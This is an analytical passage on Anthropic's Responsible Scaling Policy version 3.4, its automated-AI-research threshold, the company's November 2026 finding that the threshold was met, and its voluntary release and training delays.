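Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research is reached if either of two conditions is met. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

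*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The safety report for its newest model, dated one day earlier, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the first described the company's progress and the second a single model. Whether a threshold has been met can therefore depend on whether it applies to a model or to a trend.

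At this threshold, Anthropic's plan calls for security research, central records of all important AI development, tests of its models' alignment, better attempts to break its own safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review. It does not call for a pause. A similar threshold in version 2.2, AI R&D-5, used a different baseline and required security against theft by states. If the old policy had still applied, the November finding would probably have required Anthropic to stop training or use its escape clause.

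The company might also never have made that finding under the old policy. Karnofsky had predicted that staff would assess risk more honestly once an unwelcome answer no longer had such drastic consequences, and the November announcement fits his prediction. It is weak evidence, because the announcement appeared in a document for investors, who can sue a company that misleads them, and because METR's doubts about the July models had become public five days earlier. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic got a more candid risk assessment by no longer requiring the action that such a finding would once have triggered.

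### Whether a threshold ever stopped a release

In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic listed stronger safeguards and influence on other companies among the successes, but did not list any release that a threshold had stopped. Activating ASL-3 led the company to release models with better protection. Staff may have delayed a launch while they finished the filters, but outsiders would not have seen the delay. On the public evidence, though, the thresholds sped up safeguards and did not prevent a release.

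Anthropic held models back in November 2026, after it had dropped the commitment to pause. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies should slow down.

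*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the pauses in model launches as voluntary. Anthropic delayed training mainly to give staff time to secure the model weights and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The old policy's higher thresholds were meant to address much the same concerns, but this time the company's leaders acted on their own judgement rather than under a rule.

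The decision is evidence that a company may slow down without a specific trigger forcing it to, although Anthropic was under outside pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that it faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which was once its closest ally. Earlier that month, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

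Karnofsky had expected that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is a poor measure of what a delay costs, and the six-week delay was far shorter than the pause, perhaps of years, that Karnofsky had in mind.

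Amodei also announced a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The waiting period is exact and needs no new safeguards, so staff have less reason to argue that a model falls outside it than they had with ASL-4, though they still have to decide which models advance the frontier. The six-week delay has no fixed end, because Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if, in the company's own judgement, its progress on safety was not satisfactory by January.
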